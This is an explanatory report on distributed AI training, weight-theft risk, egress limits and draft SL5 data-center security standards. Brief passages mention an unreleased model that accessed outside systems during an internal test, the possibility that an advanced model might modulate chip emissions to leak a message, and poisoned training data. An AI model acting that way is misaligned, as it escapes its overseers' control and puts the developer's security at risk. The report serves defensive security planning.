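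Here θ_start is the set of weights all the sites started from, and θ_m is the set site m has reached. The software treats Δ as one large gradient and uses it to update the starting weights, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. All sites then continue training from the updated weights.

If Larch exchanges results every 100 steps, it sends 2 terabytes every 500 seconds instead of every 5. The average traffic falls from 3.2 terabits per second to 32 gigabits per second.

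DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Both versions require the sites to wait for each other, so a slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes this dependence. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more influence to sites that have processed more text, and sends back an updated version. If one site fails, the others continue, and the failed site catches up when it returns.

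*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google simulation of training on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that one fails every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 27% for ordinary training. A fairer comparison, also in the paper, is with training that can drop failed chips and carry on, which reached 58%. The method also cut the bandwidth needed across eight data centers from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Average benchmark scores were nearly the same, at 64.1% against 64.4% for ordinary training.

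Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization.

Less communication can make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a trade-off between reducing traffic and losing quality when the copies are combined. In one of Google's experiments, which used a mixture of faster and slower chips, the model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on image tests when the central program waited for all eight groups. When the program accepted updates as they came in, the scores dropped to 51.4 and 25.7. A short waiting period raised them to 55.3 and 37.0 without leaving any chips idle, so careful design can avoid most of the damage, at least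 in a small model.

The published results stop well short of frontier scale. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, already an old model, had 2 trillion parameters, while Google's direct comparisons with ordinary training go up to 9 billion. Import AI (2025) describes a variant called DiLoCoX that trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second links, 357 times faster than ordinary synchronization. That baseline is very weak, since sending one full gradient over such a link would take nearly half an hour. However, Google reports that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which makes success at larger scales plausible.

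### Companies that link their own sites

Google has the longest published record of multi-site training. *Gemini* (2023) describes training its largest model, Ultra, in several data centers, with data parallelism between large groups of chips and more tightly coupled methods within each group. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer chips. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the Gemini 2.5 run spent 93% of its time making progress, compared with 97% for a smaller run for the first Gemini. These figures cover failures of all kinds, so splitting the work took up at most a few percentage points of the run's time.

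The data centers for Gemini 2.5 were near each other, according to Epoch AI. Google has since assembled groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus, which Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* lists among the largest AI clusters. SemiAnalysis, a research company, had expected four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, one of them about 50 miles from the others, to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, April 2026) says Google's network can connect 134,000 of its latest chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites, but does not report a training run of that size.

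Microsoft has connected sites much farther apart. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the two Fairwater sites as parts of a network that can work on a single job, and gives land and power as the reasons for the distance. By late 2025, Microsoft had 120,000 miles of fiber for this network. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training across regions was becoming necessary but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet." So Microsoft was building partly for future models.

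OpenAI has trained models both across many sites and at a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists its GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites, and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data center in Texas to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. Pretraining is the initial stage of learning from text. Yicai called the effort OpenAI's largest training project so far. If the site was Abilene and each chip was worth about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would provide about a quarter of the computing power there now. Bigger sites have apparently made it possible to train a very large model in one place again.

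Meta's network is regional. Its Prometheus cluster spans several buildings in one area, and its first long links were no more than 150 km, beyond which they would have needed amplifiers along the way. The link between a single pair of these sites has twice the capacity of the global network Meta had built over the previous ten years. Less is known about Anthropic. Amazon's sites for it are in three states, but it isn't clear from this whether any single training run has used more than one site.

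A developer that links sites this way doesn't need one giant site, but it still needs several large ones and a lot of private fiber. Splitting a run between sites may not make it harder to interrupt. With ordinary data parallelism, a failure at either of Larch's sites stops both, at least until the software rearranges the work. Decoupled training would let the other site continue. Both methods require a full copy of the weights at each site and a constant flow of data between sites. This conflicts with the single-facility weight enclave in the draft SL5 standard.

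### Reinforcement learning at many sites

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. Epoch AI notes that this kind of training is easier to split between sites than pretraining.

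Larch could produce the attempts at many sites and update the weights at one. If 100,000 chips each wrote 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, they would send back only 16 gigabits per second in total. Sending a 2-terabyte copy of the updated weights to a site would take under three minutes over a link of 100 gigabits per second, and the site could keep working with the old version in the meantime.

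Google's latest hardware fits this division, with one chip for large-scale training and another for inference and reinforcement learning. Microsoft likewise describes training as a mixture of jobs that it can assign to different sites.

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for a few large sites more than splitting pretraining across linked sites does, because the sites where the model attempts tasks can be smaller and use ordinary connections. The sites that update the weights still need fast links, and every site that produces attempts needs a current copy of the model. The size of the effect depends on how developers divide their compute between reinforcement learning and pretraining, which they rarely disclose.

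### Volunteers on the internet

Several groups want to train models on computers owned by many different people. Epoch AI reports that three of them, Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models with billions of parameters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* describes a worry that such methods could prevent governments from tracking who can train a frontier model, which would make a halt to AI development harder to enforce.

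Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model over them would take 5,000 years. Exchanging results once every 500 steps might cut that to about ten years, and compressing the data would shorten it further. But a home computer can't hold a model of that size, so volunteers would also have to split the model across their machines, which requires much more frequent communication.

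To match Colossus 2, a volunteer project would also need the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, all available for months and supplied by people who may drop out at any time. Volunteer training could put smaller models beyond the control of any one company or state, but for now it hardly affects the assumption that frontier training needs large sites.

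## Are model weights harder to steal when they are kept in fewer places?

Keeping a model's weights in fewer places makes them somewhat harder to steal, mainly because there are fewer buildings through which a thief could reach them. But many thefts would start with a stolen password or a compromised supplier, and these would still be possible however few sites a developer uses. The number of separately guarded copies and the number of people who can reach them matter more than the number of data centers.

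### RAND's case for fewer copies

The main argument for centralizing weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 routes to stealing weights. A route made the list if the researchers found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts also helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5.

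The scores are rounded judgments, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical entry, supply chains and human spies, which are the routes most likely to depend on the number of sites.

RAND recommends centralizing all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of monitored systems at security level 2 (SL2) and above, because many other protections depend on it. A developer cannot encrypt, monitor or restrict access to a copy it has forgotten about, and a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. One precedent RAND cites is an incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, which is larger than a frontier model's weights.

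At SL3, the developer keeps weights in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps with separate copies for training, research and serving public users. No more than 20 people can make another copy, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one.

The argument for keeping weights in fewer places is about copies and the systems that store them, not the number of sites. A developer with one site could still have dozens of stray copies on researchers' servers, more than a developer with ten sites and one tightly managed copy at each.

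### Which routes run through a site?

RAND groups the 38 routes into nine categories. It does not sort them by geography, but for most categories it is clear whether geography matters much.

| Category | Routes | What another site adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to systems | 7 | Another perimeter, with its own locks and guards |
| Eavesdropping and access to isolated networks | 3 | More equipment and cables to listen to |
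| Human spies and insiders | 5 | Local staff, though headquarters staff stay the same |
| Supply chain | 3 | Hardware deliveries and local contractors, though the software stays the same |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | More chances of a wrong setting or an overlooked copy |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Little |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 4 | Little |
| Flaws in the access control system | 4 | Little |
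| AI-specific, such as imitating a model from its outputs | 5 | Little |

By this rough sorting, 10 routes depend mainly on the sites, 17 hardly depend on them, and 11 are mixed. Closing sites therefore cannot solve the whole problem, although the counts don't show which route a thief would choose.

Two of RAND's precedents show that keeping data in fewer places protects against some attacks but not others. In 2007, masked thieves raided a Chicago data center where several companies kept their machines. A company with no machines there was not exposed to that raid. In 2013, attackers got into the retailer Target's network through a supplier of heating and cooling services, which would have worked just as well if Target had kept all its data in one building.

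Hardware tampering can belong to either group. A device hidden in a cabinet affects one site, but a flaw built into a network card at the factory can reach every site that buys the card.

### How much risk does each extra site add?

Suppose every site has the same yearly chance, p, of a breach that gives away the weights, and that breaches at different sites are independent. The chance of a breach at one or more of n sites is then:

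P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly risk of at least one theft is 5.9% with three sites and 45% with 30. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. On these assumptions, going from 30 sites to three removes most of the risk.

Breaches are not really independent. One developer's sites tend to run the same software and answer to the same administrators, so a single stolen account might open all of them. Let c be the yearly chance of a shared breach that exposes every site at once, and let p now cover only local breaches:

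P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

If each site still has a total risk of about 2%, but three quarters of it is shared (c = 1.5% and p = 0.5%), the combined risk is 3.0% for three sites and 15% for 30. If all of the risk is shared, the combined risk is 2% for any number of sites.

Attackers also respond to what the developer does. If a spy agency has a fixed budget and the developer closes 27 of its 30 sites, each remaining site could face ten times the effort. If that raised each site's risk of theft from 2% to 20%, the overall risk would be slightly higher with three sites than with the original 30.

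| Assumption | 3 sites | 30 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches, 2% per site | 5.9% | 45% |
| Three quarters of each site's risk is shared | 3.0% | 15% |
| All risk is shared | 2% | 2% |
| Independent breaches, but attackers concentrate on the three sites | 49% | 45% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since ten times the money rarely buys ten times the chance of success. The developer can also concentrate its effort. RAND's measures for SL3 include hourly sweeps for intruders and at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every path to the machines, which are easier to pay for at three sites than at 30. In this model, three sites are safer than 30 as long as the yearly risk at each of the three is below about 18%.

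Larger sites also need more people, so merging ten sites into one does not remove all the technicians and contractors, and any who remain could take a bribe or plug in a device. A developer has more control over how many people can reach the weights through software. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how small that number needs to be. Some thought weights could not be secure unless it fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

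Real sites also differ in how well they are guarded. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, has a 1% yearly risk of a breach at each of its two domestic sites and a 10% risk at its foreign site, and that breaches are independent. Its yearly risk of at least one breach is 11.8%. Closing a domestic site would lower that only to 10.9%, but closing the foreign one would lower it to 2.0%. Larch should therefore focus more on its weakest site than on its number of sites.

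### How fast can weights leave?

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out. An *egress limit* is a cap, enforced by hardware, on how fast data can leave a protected area. It works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers.

Sending out one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second and 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Two bytes are roughly enough to identify one token of text, so a service that produces a million tokens per second needs about 16 megabits per second for its answers. The same bandwidth could carry out 1 terabyte in about six days.

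| Outgoing speed | Time for 1 TB to leave | Tokens per second it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7 kilobits/s | 20 years | 800 |
| 1 megabit/s | 93 days | 62,500 |
| 16 megabits/s | 6 days | 1 million |
| 1 gigabit/s | 2.2 hours | 62.5 million |

The first row corresponds to RAND's example of a limit for SL4, which caps all the data leaving a protected area in a year at 5% of the size of the weights. RAND says that setting the right threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, a public service producing a million tokens per second would send out more than a thousand times as much data as this limit allows.

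A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND says that a copy with less precise numbers can still perform well, and that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. At a tenth of the size, the six days become 14 hours and the 93 days become nine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns that compression makes theft more feasible, but still describes upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defenses.

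The limits can be tight for a model that only the developer's staff use. If 1,000 employees each receive ten tokens per second, their traffic is a hundredth of the public service's, and taking out 1 terabyte at that rate would take 19 months. Researchers who run their own code on the weights need more freedom, so RAND suggests giving each a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte of output. One researcher would need 83 years to take out a terabyte under that quota. Fifty researchers would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the data were enough, so the quota must be combined with monitoring and a cap on the number of accounts.

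AI agents may produce far more text than employees can read. But if their tools and working files are inside the protected area, only the finished results have to leave it. A developer can therefore keep an unreleased model in one place behind a low-bandwidth connection without losing much of its usefulness.

A public service cannot do the same, because its connection has to carry all its customers' traffic. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out customers and attract attention, so the danger is a slower theft mixed in with normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining egress limits, which it says Anthropic uses, with checks that every outgoing message matches a request and that the model produced the answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that such checks could slow the theft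 of a whole model enough to matter, but would not stop someone from leaking a small secret.

Spreading a public service across several protected areas can reduce the bandwidth each connection needs. If ten areas share the million tokens per second equally, each needs only 1.6 megabits per second, and a thief inside one of them would need 58 days to remove 1 terabyte. A thief who had broken the software in all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each, which would again take six days. A developer can divide one large site into many protected areas instead of using different locations, because in RAND's scheme an area can be a whole data center or a single device.

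RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that each side could be right about a different kind of model, because limits are strong for an internal model with few users and much weaker for a popular public one. Limits are also impractical between sites that train one model together, because those sites exchange far more data than a thief would need to steal.

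### Why inference spreads copies

Each group of chips that answers requests needs the weights in its own memory. One Fairwater rack could hold seven copies of a 2-terabyte model in memory if it stored nothing else. A large inference site may therefore contain thousands of copies.

Extra copies of the weights add little risk when they are behind the same guards and network controls. The risk grows when the developer puts a copy somewhere with different guards, administrators or owners.

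Developers keep their weights in several places mainly because no single site has enough chips for the largest developers, so they rent wherever chips and power are available. If Anthropic serves its models from Colossus 2, for example, its weights are on machines that belong to a competitor, SpaceX. A developer has even less control over its weights when it lets a customer run the model on the customer's own premises.

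A developer can limit how widely its most capable model is copied by keeping it at one or two sites and sending only older or smaller models to the rest. It will need more sites once it releases the capable model to the public and demand exceeds what those one or two can serve. Reinforcement learning at many sites can spread copies even before a release.

### What encrypted processing protects

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or traveling over a network. To compute with them, a chip normally has to decrypt them, and then anyone with enough control over the machine can read them. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by having the chip decrypt the weights in a sealed area that outside software, including the machine's operating system, cannot read.

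RAND says the sealed area should generate the encryption key and never release it. It should run only code that auditors have checked and the developer has signed, and that code should be able to output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

If all of this worked, a cloud company's administrators could run the machines without being able to read the model. Renting from a competitor would be less dangerous, and each additional site would add less to the risk of theft. But a flaw in the approved code could expose the weights at every site at once.

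In 2024, RAND found that its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but it considered the technology immature. The versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. This is a serious gap at a rented or foreign site, where the developer may not trust the people with physical access.

The work was still unfinished in July 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what the field should do next. The respondents ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance and building a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses, as a conflict of interest, that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

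### Research secrets are harder to contain

None of these measures does much to protect a developer's research methods. A 2,000-character page of notes passes through a 1-megabit connection in less than a fiftieth of a second, and an employee can carry the idea out from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which outsiders could acquire such *algorithmic insights*. The people they consulted considered human spies and careless staff highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Staff may reveal an insight in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

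The losses from stolen methods could be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that rate, stealing a year and a half of methods it lacked would help a rival as much as having five times as many chips. China has perhaps a fifth of America's AI compute, so methods could be a more valuable target for it than any one set of weights. The estimate assumes that an old trend continues and that the thief can apply what it stole.

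Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization rather than centralization, so that each person and system holds only part of the knowledge. At the highest levels, this means isolated, shielded workplaces, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These rules would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to discuss ideas but seldom need to copy a model.

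Keeping weights in fewer places can help a little to protect a developer's methods, since weights reveal some of them. But the code that describes those methods is much smaller than a model and usually easier to reach. In 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from Mistral, a French developer, and offered them for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The roughly 5 gigabytes included code for training and fine-tuning. Even a limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data would have let that much out in about 11 hours. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected.

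### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). None appears to have become public since.

RAND counts at least one leak, and possibly two, of a model that was among the best available at the time. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with outside researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. Both leaks came from copies that the developer had given to others, which supports RAND's advice to track every copy.

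The known security failures of 2026 also had little to do with where the data centers were:

- Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
- A few people in a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group guessed the model's online location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group could use the model, but there is no report that it obtained the weights.
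- The hackers had entered Mercor through a shared open-source tool and allegedly took about 4 terabytes, as Tom's Hardware reported. The weights of a large model could be smaller than that.
- The security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during a security test and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

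In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation requires only access to the public service, so neither moving the weights nor guarding them better would prevent it. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original.

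These cases probably understate what states do, because spy agencies benefit from keeping their thefts secret, while criminals who want to sell stolen data have to advertise it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Thefts by a data center insider or through hardware tampering would be among the hardest for outsiders to discover.

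Even if every theft became public, the absence of known thefts would not rule out a substantial risk. If each of five leading developers had an 18% chance of a theft every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years (15 developer-years). The absence of known thefts is therefore compatible with the 2% risk used in the model above, but also with a risk several times higher.

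## What do the proposed security levels require of a data center?

At SL5, the highest proposed security level, a data center would need a shielded building, a network with no internet connection, specially designed chips and heavily vetted staff. The draft standard for SL5 would also require all the machines that work together on a protected model's weights to be in one facility, which could rule out training a model at several sites. Builders would have to plan for much of this before construction.

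### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit that Thiergart co-leads, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The draft adds to SP 800-53, a widely used catalog of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a developer would also need many ordinary protections.

Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker in RAND's definition of SL5, who has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The main user they have in mind is a developer whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. They expect this developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so customers cannot reach anything on the protected network. A developer that also wanted to sell access would have to keep another copy of the model outside that network, where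 a spy could target it instead.

The protected network is *air-gapped*, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. It contains the weight enclaves, the only places where machines have direct access to the weights. Training, inference and research on the model's internal workings all happen in these enclaves.

Suppose a researcher at Larch, the hypothetical developer, wants to test a new training method. The researcher works in a secured room, which can be at Larch's offices in another city, and asks the model in the enclave to design an experiment. The answer leaves the enclave through a connection with an egress limit. To save bandwidth, the enclave can send only the result, without the model's intermediate reasoning. The experiment then runs on other machines in the protected network, where researchers can try out code fairly freely. Code that needs the weights must pass tests and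 be cryptographically signed before it enters the enclave, where nobody can write and run code interactively.

Even with an air gap, Larch must bring in training data from outside. The draft requires Larch to hold this data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks, such as text that would teach the model to misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

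### Why the rules could prevent multi-site training

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer above the egress limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by a courier.

If Larch splits the training of its trillion-parameter model between two sites in the ordinary way, each site has to send a 2-terabyte gradient every 5 seconds. At an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, sending one gradient would take about six months. A courier would be much faster but would still take hours.

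Larch could let each site train alone and exchange results once a day, as in DiLoCo. At 5 seconds per step, each site would take more than 17,000 steps between exchanges, so their copies of the model would have far longer to drift apart than in Epoch AI's 500-step example.

Reinforcement learning might work better, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that it could be done with daily exchanges. If 100,000 chips at a second site produced 16 gigabits of attempts per second, they would produce about 173 terabytes a day. A courier could carry that much, but the attempts would come from a model that was a day or two out of date when Larch used them.

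The rest of the protected network can span several facilities. Traffic on each link between them has to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link against a leading state, and that new evidence could change the requirements. If the links can't be made safe, they write, the rule on physical media would "significantly constrain or preclude" training across distant sites.

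Better encryption would protect data on the cable, but not from an attacker who controls a machine at one end. A link that can carry a gradient in 16 seconds can carry a copy of the weights just as quickly, because the two are the same size. Two enclaves joined by such a link would in effect be a single enclave, and both buildings would need guarding.

The single-facility rule therefore favors very large sites. How large a site must be depends partly on what counts as a facility, which the draft does not define precisely. The six buildings that Oracle says it has delivered at Abilene hold about 127,000 H100-equivalents each. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's reported pretraining would fill about two of them. The draft requires protected cable routes for enclave traffic between buildings, so an enclave may be able to span more than one building on a campus. If each building needed its own enclave,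 it might be impossible to train a frontier model under these rules even on a single campus.

Inference is easier to reconcile with the standard, because Larch could set up enclaves at several sites and send each one a copy of the finished model by courier.

### The building, the staff and the chips

The construction rules come from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Sensors cover every entrance, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if the sensitive material is locked away. Pipes, ducts and cables must not open a gap in the barrier, which takes more work in a liquid-cooled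 data center than in an office.

Computers also leak information through radio waves and small changes in the power they draw. The draft requires radio shielding around the secure area and equipment that hides the power changes, and it bans wireless devices. Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, which cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. One reason for this second layer is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send out a message. Whether the racks need shielding this strong is still an open question.

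These measures are meant to stop people from getting in and secrets from getting out, and they would do little against drones or missiles.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the top level, who need a new background check every 13 months, may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two authorized people have to be there at all times. A repair technician from a supplier needs a top-level escort throughout the visit. Providing escorts could be a heavy burden, because hardware at the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

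The chips need a stronger form of confidential computing than today's products offer. Each chip needs its own secret keys, encrypted links to other chips, resistance to physical tampering, and a way to refuse unsigned code. It also has to control access to its own memory, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Current chips also cannot prevent an attacker from combining approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

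Other parts of a data center raise similar concerns. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage owners from buying components from China.

### A simpler design that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 building used only for inference. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by *data diodes*, devices that let data pass in only one direction. For example, one diode could carry requests in and another answers out. The design also calls for mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as specified.

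In 2024, RAND thought no one could yet build an SL5 system. It now says proven technologies are enough for this design, which gains security by giving up flexibility. The software is fixed, connections are limited, and few people can enter. RAND recommends such buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Detailed design and prototyping are still to come, so the evidence for the design comes from its components rather than from a working building.

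Comer (of RAND) and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started with the losses the owner has to prevent, listed the steps needed to run a model, and removed every step and feature they could do without. Their design has no ordinary networking, and users have to accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding protections to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

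A developer could put buildings of this kind in many places, but they would not protect the model during training. A spy who could not get into the inference building might steal the weights from the training site before the developer delivered them.

### Gaps in official standards

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment: how users get access, how administrators manage the machines, and how the site processes and stores data. It leaves out the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, staff, and the supply chain, so an operator could follow the whole draft and still have an unguarded substation. NIST plans to cover these areas in separate work.

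The draft lists threats and possible solutions but sets no security levels. One threat comes from the small processor on each server that lets administrators restart or update the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so an attacker who takes it over can bypass many other protections. Another problem is that customers, model owners and data center operators share machines without fully trusting each other, as is the case for any developer that uses rented chips.

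Guo and Tomlinson also treat multi-site training as a threat, because attackers could intercept or alter traffic on the long-distance links. The SL5 draft restricts such training, but Guo and Tomlinson do not, and none of their six groups of solutions deals specifically with those links. They mention egress limits only as an option for some high-security sites.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. Stricter standards may follow. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop that included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and an AI data center version of the ICD 705 building rules.

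The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed several common older standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, as they apply to a site where one company trains frontier models. It found that most of their measures are still useful, but that the standards were not designed for AI training.

Ordinary data centers inspect traffic where it enters or leaves, but in AI training most traffic passes between chips inside the building. It moves at speeds that make inspection difficult, and the chip networks have no inspection points. The saved copies that let a training run recover from a crash are also complete, portable copies of the model, and the standards do not require enough protection for them. Investigating a possible break-in is expensive because the chips may have to sit idle. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to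 SP 800-53, the approach Thiergart and colleagues took.

### What developers commit to

OpenAI bases its public security commitments on some of these older standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes a security program aligned with ISO 27001 and related standards, with SOC 2 audits. For unreleased models, it promises encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people, and detailed access logs. OpenAI also screens staff and, when it runs models, restricts outgoing data by default.

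The security chapter of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention any security level, and its measures are too general to place on the scale. For example, OpenAI commits to encrypting weights in storage and on the network, but the chapter does not mention protecting them while a chip is using them. OpenAI says the list of measures is incomplete, so its actual security may be stronger. The company presents the framework as an explanation of how its practices fit California and EU law, and describes its wider approach to severe risks in a separate Preparedness Framework.

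OpenAI tightened its requirements in August after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported stricter rules on network access and permissions. OpenAI also began to halt any process that triggers a security alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

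Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to its acknowledgments, this does not imply endorsement. MATS, a research training program, reports that the SL5 team is now working with frontier developers on prototypes of mock SL5 data centers. Both suggest that developers are interested, but neither is a commitment to build an SL5 data center.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5, and on the present path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches that level. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI developers could stop a state from stealing model weights.

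### Lead times and the 2028 target

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change some software and procedures. Work that takes longer, such as designing a chip or constructing a building, has to be finished before the developer knows whether it will be needed.

| Requirement | When to decide | If the owner waits |
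|---|---|---|
| Fences and controlled areas around the building | When choosing the site and its layout | There may not be enough land |
| Sealed walls, shielding and protected power | When designing the building | Builders have to work around running machines, or clear them out |
| Security features in chips | Before the chip design goes to the factory | The owner has to buy new chips |
| Vetted staff | Before they need access | New checks cannot cover construction workers who have left |
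| Air gap and egress limits | When planning networks and software | Researchers have to change how they work |

Chips are the easiest of the physical items to replace, since owners buy new ones every few years. But the security features have to exist first, and Thiergart and colleagues say that these take years to develop and that buyers have to influence chipmakers at the design stage. A building lasts much longer than its chips, so a mistake in the building is harder to undo. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend including security from the start, partly because fixing problems later costs more.

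As of December 2026, the start of 2028 is 13 months away and the end of 2029 is about three years away. The largest sites due in that period are Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion. Owners who want any of these sites to reach SL5 must make the main decisions about walls, shielding and layout now. It may already be too late for the finished buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin. An owner could instead convert one building or add a secure one on the same campus. That might be enough to run a model for internal research, but perhaps not to train the next one.

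### Cost, speed and dependence on government

The SL5 draft has no cost estimate, but delay may matter more than the price of shielding and guards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled the finances of data centers and found that how soon a site can start operating affects returns more than energy costs or taxes. At the chip prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, a 1-gigawatt site would contain about $15 billion of chips. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, each month they sit idle wastes about $250 million. Planning security before construction avoids some of this delay, which is the Task Force's main argument for starting early.

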